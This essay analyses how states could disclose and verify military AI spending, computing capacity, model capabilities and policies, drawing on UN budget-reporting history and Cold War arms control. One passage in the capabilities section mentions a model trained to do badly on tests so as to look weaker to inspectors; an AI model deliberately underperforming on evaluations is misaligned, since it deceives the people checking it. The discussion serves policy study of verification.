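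In one of Coe and Vaynman's cases, Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured anyone, and the United States invaded in 2003. Between the world wars, Britain resisted general arms inspections for fear of revealing its weaknesses. The limits on battleships were more successful because governments could check compliance by spying.

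In the Cold War, most American and Soviet agreements covered weapons that each side could monitor from outside. The two countries accepted inspections in the treaty on intermediate-range missiles only after they came to see inspections as less risky. Domestic change may also make inspections easier to accept. According to New Books Network's summary of *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), a later book by Vaynman, uncertainty caused by new leaders or social unrest can make arms control possible.

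Earlier scholars put more weight on domestic opposition to arms control. Coe and Vaynman reply that opponents have a strong case only because the rival usually refuses inspections thorough enough to convince them it would not cheat. Their cases fit this argument well, but they come from only three settings, which Coe and Vaynman chose, and a state can refuse inspectors for several reasons at once.

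On this theory, agreements on AI look difficult. Coe and Vaynman say that warships should be easier to limit than equally powerful cyber weapons, because warships are large and look nothing like civilian goods. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, add that inspections reveal more when a technology is spread widely through the armed forces and the economy. Military AI is hard to tell from civilian AI, and AI is spread through both the armed forces and the economy. But "AI" covers several things that a state could declare, and agreements on some would be much more difficult than on others.

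### Budgets

A government could declare what it spent on military AI in the past year, divided into research, purchases and running costs. The total would reveal very little, but a breakdown by project would reveal more. Coe and Vaynman warn that even voluntary reports can let a rival infer things the state left out.

A country's declaration of its AI investment is hard to check. Outsiders can compare it with contracts and company accounts, but these omit secret programmes. To confirm that the declaration is complete, foreign auditors would have to read the classified accounts, which would also reveal everything else in them. *Soviet proposals for international reduction of military budgets* (Becker, 1977) identified this difficulty during the Cold War. Limits on budgets need more cooperation than limits on missiles, because satellites can be used to count missile silos but not to measure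 spending.

Governments have trouble counting their own AI spending, so an honest mistake could also look like cheating. If a government declared 5 billion one year and then found another 3 billion in its logistics budget, a rival might reasonably suspect that the government had hidden the money.

### Computing capacity

Computing hardware is the easiest part of AI to inspect. A state could declare its large data centres, their electricity supply and the number of advanced chips in each. Other states could compare the declaration with satellite images and sales records, and inspectors could visit to count the chips. These checks would still miss small undeclared sites and smuggled chips.

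Counting chips doesn't show what they are used for. Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally save a record of the model they were training. The developer would later explain how it had trained its models, and inspectors would test whether the explanation matched the records. The tests would need to run on computers that both sides trusted, because the training methods and the finished models are valuable secrets.

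A rival could use a list of data centres to choose targets. This matters more than usual for AI because, as Fudenberg and Koh note, some writers think the United States and China could restrain each other by threatening to sabotage or destroy data centres. Disclosure has a further disadvantage for China, because an honest count of its Nvidia chips would show the United States how well export controls were working and perhaps where to tighten them.

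The trade-off is milder for commercial sites, which hold few military secrets and whose owners often advertise them, but severe for secret military sites like those in the Pentagon's AI Arsenal plan. An agreement might therefore cover only commercial data centres, but a state that wanted to cheat could then do so at its military ones.

### Model capabilities

States could instead declare how well their best models do on agreed tests, including models that they or their companies have not released. These results are much closer to what a rival wants to know than a budget is. Outside testers could check them if they had access to the models.

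But testers with enough access might learn how to copy a model or get around its safeguards. The results would also show a rival how close the two sides were, which can make a race more dangerous. If testers check whether a model can break into a particular kind of network, the other side learns that they are worried about that kind of network.

A state could also cheat by submitting a weaker model or training its model to do badly on tests. A state under a limit on capabilities would want to look weak, but one trying to deter an attack might want to look strong, so testers would need to guard against both. They could be sure of the result only if they knew that the state had no better model elsewhere, which would probably require inspecting its computing resources as well.

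### Military AI policy

A government could also publish its rules for using AI, including who must approve an attack and how its forces must test new systems. The United States published a directive on autonomy in weapons in 2012. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

Publishing such rules reveals almost nothing, but a rival can hardly check whether they are followed. A drone that waits for a person's approval looks the same as one that doesn't, and a software update could turn one into the other. If Coe and Vaynman's argument is right, states will probably find declarations of this kind the easiest to agree on, since neither side has to open anything to inspectors. Diplomacy on military AI has so far consisted mostly of such declarations.

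### Forty-five years of UN budget reports

States already have a system for exchanging information on military spending. In 1980, the General Assembly created what is now the UN Report on Military Expenditures. Governments are asked to report by 30 April each year what their armed forces spent in the latest year for which they have figures. Reporting is voluntary, and there are four forms. The full form is a grid with the branches of the armed forces along the top and dozens of types of spending down the side. The simplified form lists four broad types of spending, the third form has only a total, and the fourth is a "nil" report for states without military spending.

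None of the forms has a line for AI, so most AI spending would fall under research, electronics or purchased services. Even the full form can leave out a lot of detail. The United Nations' *Objective information on military matters, including transparency of military expenditures* (2025) shows that Australia filled in the grid for 2024 but put all 14.1 billion Australian dollars of its procurement under "Other".

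The UN's disarmament office counted 66 reports on military spending in 2025, from about a third of the UN's 193 members, up from 58 the year before (UNODA, 2026). The record is 81 reports, for spending in 2001 (Wezeman and Wezeman, *International transparency in arms procurement and military expenditure as confidence-building measures*).

Most of the biggest military spenders have not been reporting to the UN. Wezeman and Wezeman found that, by the end of 2023, the United States had filed nothing since its report for 2015. Russia had not reported since 2020, China had not reported since 2021, and Saudi Arabia had never reported. By July 2025, the UN had received reports from 62 governments, but not from these four, India or Britain. The United States, China and Russia together accounted for 51 per cent of the world's military spending in 2025, according to SIPRI's *Global military spending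 rise continues as European and Asian expenditures surge* (2026).

A country can fail to report to the UN and still be open about its military spending. South Africa was not on the July 2025 list either, though it publishes one of the most detailed national military budgets. Kazakhstan filed the full form that year, though SIPRI had found only a single total in its national budget. Reports can also be inaccurate, because the UN's database automatically shows whatever governments submit. The UN lists Kuwait as having filed a nil report, even though the country has an army, a navy and an air force.

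The system could still be an easy place to start disclosing AI spending. UNODA already encourages states with military space programmes to mention that spending in the remarks attached to their forms, and it could ask for AI spending in the same way without negotiating a treaty. However, states would have to say what they counted as AI, and the request would do little to ease the rivalry between the United States and China unless both countries started reporting again.

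### Why agreed budget cuts failed

The UN form began as preparation for a much more ambitious plan to cut military spending. In 1973 the Soviet Union proposed that the five permanent members of the Security Council cut their military budgets by 10 per cent and give part of the savings to developing countries. UNODA (2019) reports that the General Assembly approved the plan by 83 votes to 2, with 38 abstentions. But China, France, Britain and the United States refused to join the committee that was to distribute the money, and the committee never formally met.

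The United States objected that there was no agreed way to measure military spending or verify the cuts. A British minister gave a similar explanation in Hansard (1977), adding that there was too little information about some states' budgets. These objections were reasonable, because a government could cut its published military budget by 10 per cent by moving a missile programme to another ministry. This would be especially easy for a government that published only a total.

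Mexico persuaded the Assembly to study the measurement problem separately. Experts designed a reporting form in 1976, and the Assembly adopted it in 1980 after a few governments had tested it. Another group then worked on comparing prices, and by 1985 it had calculated special exchange rates for military purchases from data supplied by a few states. Military prices turned out to follow different patterns from civilian ones, so ordinary exchange rates would have been misleading. Governments never used the new rates regularly.

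The Soviet Union called all this a distraction from real cuts and would not fill in the form, but Western governments would not negotiate cuts until states had filled it in. Diplomats in the UN Disarmament Commission spent a decade on principles for reducing budgets. By 1987 they disagreed about only one paragraph, on transparency, comparability and reliable data, and they had still not fully agreed on it in 1989.

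That same year, Britain and the Soviet Union jointly wrote a resolution in favour of openness about military matters. The quarrel over the form ended, but the negotiations on cuts ended too. The form is still in use, and UNODA's *Military Expenditure* describes its main purpose now as building confidence.

Checking military budgets was a separate problem from comparing them. UN experts concluded in 1982 that verifying a budget agreement would mean counting soldiers and equipment as well as examining economic data. If inspectors had to count tanks anyway, the two sides could have limited tanks directly instead of budgets. The same argument applies to AI, because verifying an agreement on AI budgets would probably require checks on chips and data centres.

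### International declarations on military AI

The UN has discussed military AI but has not produced a treaty. The General Assembly passed its first resolution on the subject in December 2024, affirming that international law applies and asking states for their views. A second resolution a year later called for informal talks in Geneva in 2026. Separate talks on autonomous weapons are about which weapons to ban or regulate. The scientific panel on AI that the UN created in 2025 covers only civilian uses.

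The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits called REAIM, short for Responsible AI in the Military Domain. More than 60 states, including the United States and China, backed the call to action at the first summit, in The Hague in February 2023. About 60 supported a more detailed "blueprint" in Seoul in September 2024, but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 states present signed the final document, and the United States and China did not.

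The United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy at the 2023 summit. More than 50 states have endorsed it, though not China or Russia. Endorsing states promise, among other things, to review the legality of their systems, test them, train the people who use them and remain able to switch them off. They also promise to publish appropriate information about how they carry out these measures.

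None of these documents covers what states spend on AI. They deal with how armed forces should use it, which is hard to check. Support from the two largest military powers has shrunk even though signing would have revealed almost nothing, so the trade-off between transparency and security doesn't explain the decline very well. Ordinary politics, such as a new American administration's dislike of international AI rules, probably explains more of it.

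### Confidence-building measures and joint testing

Confidence-building measures are small steps, such as hotlines and advance notice of exercises, that make misunderstandings less likely without limiting anyone's weapons. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre suggested several for AI in *AI and International Stability* (2021), including an agreement on how autonomous ships and aircraft should behave near each other, modelled on a 1972 US-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea. A 2023 workshop run by OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley, added ideas such as sharing reports of AI accidents and testing models jointly.

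Most of these measures avoid the trade-off because they do not require anyone to open a secret site. For example, other navies can see for themselves whether a drone boat keeps its distance. But such rules mainly prevent accidents. A planner would still have to guess whether a rival's AI budget had doubled.

Governments have gone further in sharing information about civilian AI. In November 2024, the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore and others formed a network of AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that study and test advanced models. The British and American institutes jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release that year, and the network has since run joint exercises to compare testing methods. The institutes mostly depend on companies for access to models, and they don't collect figures on military spending.

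China does not belong to the network. Its members are mostly allies or close partners, so a British tester who learns something about an American model is not much of a threat to the United States. The network therefore shows that governments can agree on how to test a model, but it gives little evidence about whether rivals would let each other run those tests.

### Measuring a slower pace

Interest in measurement grew after Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September 2026 for "pacing the frontier", or slowing AI development so that safety research can catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk, who lead competing companies, soon supported the idea. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that pacing would require. Critics warned that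 government intervention might mainly protect the leading companies.

Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump later revoked, came when computing seemed the obvious thing to measure. It required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. But according to Jared Kaplan, most of Anthropic's 2026 models needed fewer operations, so a limit at that level would have missed them. His article was about measuring capabilities instead. Capabilities are a better guide to danger, but measuring them requires much more access.

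Measurements would also have to cover AI models that companies have not yet shown to others, because that delay makes it harder to keep to an agreed pace. Measuring speed alone would not be enough, because in Fudenberg and Koh's model a company that is already too far ahead of safety research remains dangerous while it pauses.

The open letter's signatories, like the West in the 1970s, want better measurement before an agreement. The UN's experts produced a workable form, but it took seven years and no cuts followed. AI researchers have an advantage because they already test models constantly, mostly in similar ways. But they don't have seven years if AI keeps improving at roughly its present speed. They could start with rough measures and improve them later, as long as both sides accept that early results will contain mistakes.

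### Can AI budgets be compared?

One objection to publishing AI budgets is that the figures would be misleading even if every government were honest, because the same money buys different things in different countries. Suppose a Chinese programme and an American one each spend $100 million, half on engineers and half on chips. If engineers cost half as much in China but chips cost 50 per cent more, the Chinese programme gets twice as much engineering and a third fewer chips. At American prices it would be worth $133 million. A planner could not tell from either total that the Chinese programme is short of chips.

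In 1978 the Soviet Union wanted the UN to let countries express military budget cuts as percentages, so that nobody would have to compare roubles with dollars. Percentages would also be of some use for AI budgets. A 40 per cent rise in China's military AI budget in a year, measured in yuan and with the same definition, would be informative whatever a yuan was worth in dollars, but it would not show who was ahead. And if chips became much cheaper, a budget could stay the same while the armed forces bought far more computing.

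Another option is for governments to publish quantities, such as the number of chips and engineers, alongside their spending. This deals with most of the price problem but reveals more, so governments may accept it only for civilian programmes. A third option is to use the UN's special exchange rates. Experts would need detailed prices to calculate these for AI, and would have to update them often because those prices change quickly.

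Supporters of disclosure can also point out that rivals already compare budgets using worse figures. For example, there was no official Chinese total to compare with the American general's forecast of $70 billion. An official figure might be harder to dismiss, but people may also trust it too much. On balance, the objection is a good reason not to rank countries by their AI budgets, but a much weaker reason not to publish them, since a planner who knows how the spending is defined can still learn a lot from changes in it.

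### One-sided, private or public

A government can publish its own figures without negotiating with anyone, as the United States already does with most of its defence budget. The figures help the country's own legislators as well as foreigners. But the government chooses what to include and can stop at any time. Rivals also get the information without giving anything in return, so they have less reason to offer their own. The American example has not led China to publish a breakdown of its defence budget.

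Governments can also exchange figures privately. The 57 members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which include the United States and Russia, must exchange information on their military budgets every year, but they don't publish it. Wezeman and Wezeman count 46 members, or 81 per cent, that shared this information for 2022, compared with 32 per cent of UN members that reported publicly. The comparison makes private exchange look better than it should, because the OSCE requires the information and European states are also the most willing to report to the UN.

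In a private exchange, officials can give details they would not want a third country to see, and they can ask each other questions. A Chinese official could ask whether the $54.6 billion for the Pentagon's drone group had been appropriated or only requested, and get an answer the same day. Officials also have less reason to boast, since no investors or voters are listening. But legislators, journalists and outside analysts can't correct the figures. Private exchange also depends on political relations. Wezeman and Wezeman name Russia's failure to report to the OSCE among the most notable gaps in 2023, when confidence between Russia and its neighbours was low.

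Public reporting to an international body lets everyone see the same figures, based on the same definitions. Outside researchers can check these figures against contracts and satellite images. Governments may be reluctant to do so publicly for fear of revealing their sources. But states disclose less when everyone can read their reports, and the UN's experience suggests that the most important states may not take part.

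The trade-off between transparency and security favours publishing total AI spending, which reveals little, and exchanging the breakdown privately. The United States and China could try this for one year's spending without promising to limit anything. At first, neither would have much reason to believe the other's figures. But over several years, each could compare them with the data centres it saw the other build. A government that understated its spending would have to keep its false figures consistent with more and more evidence.
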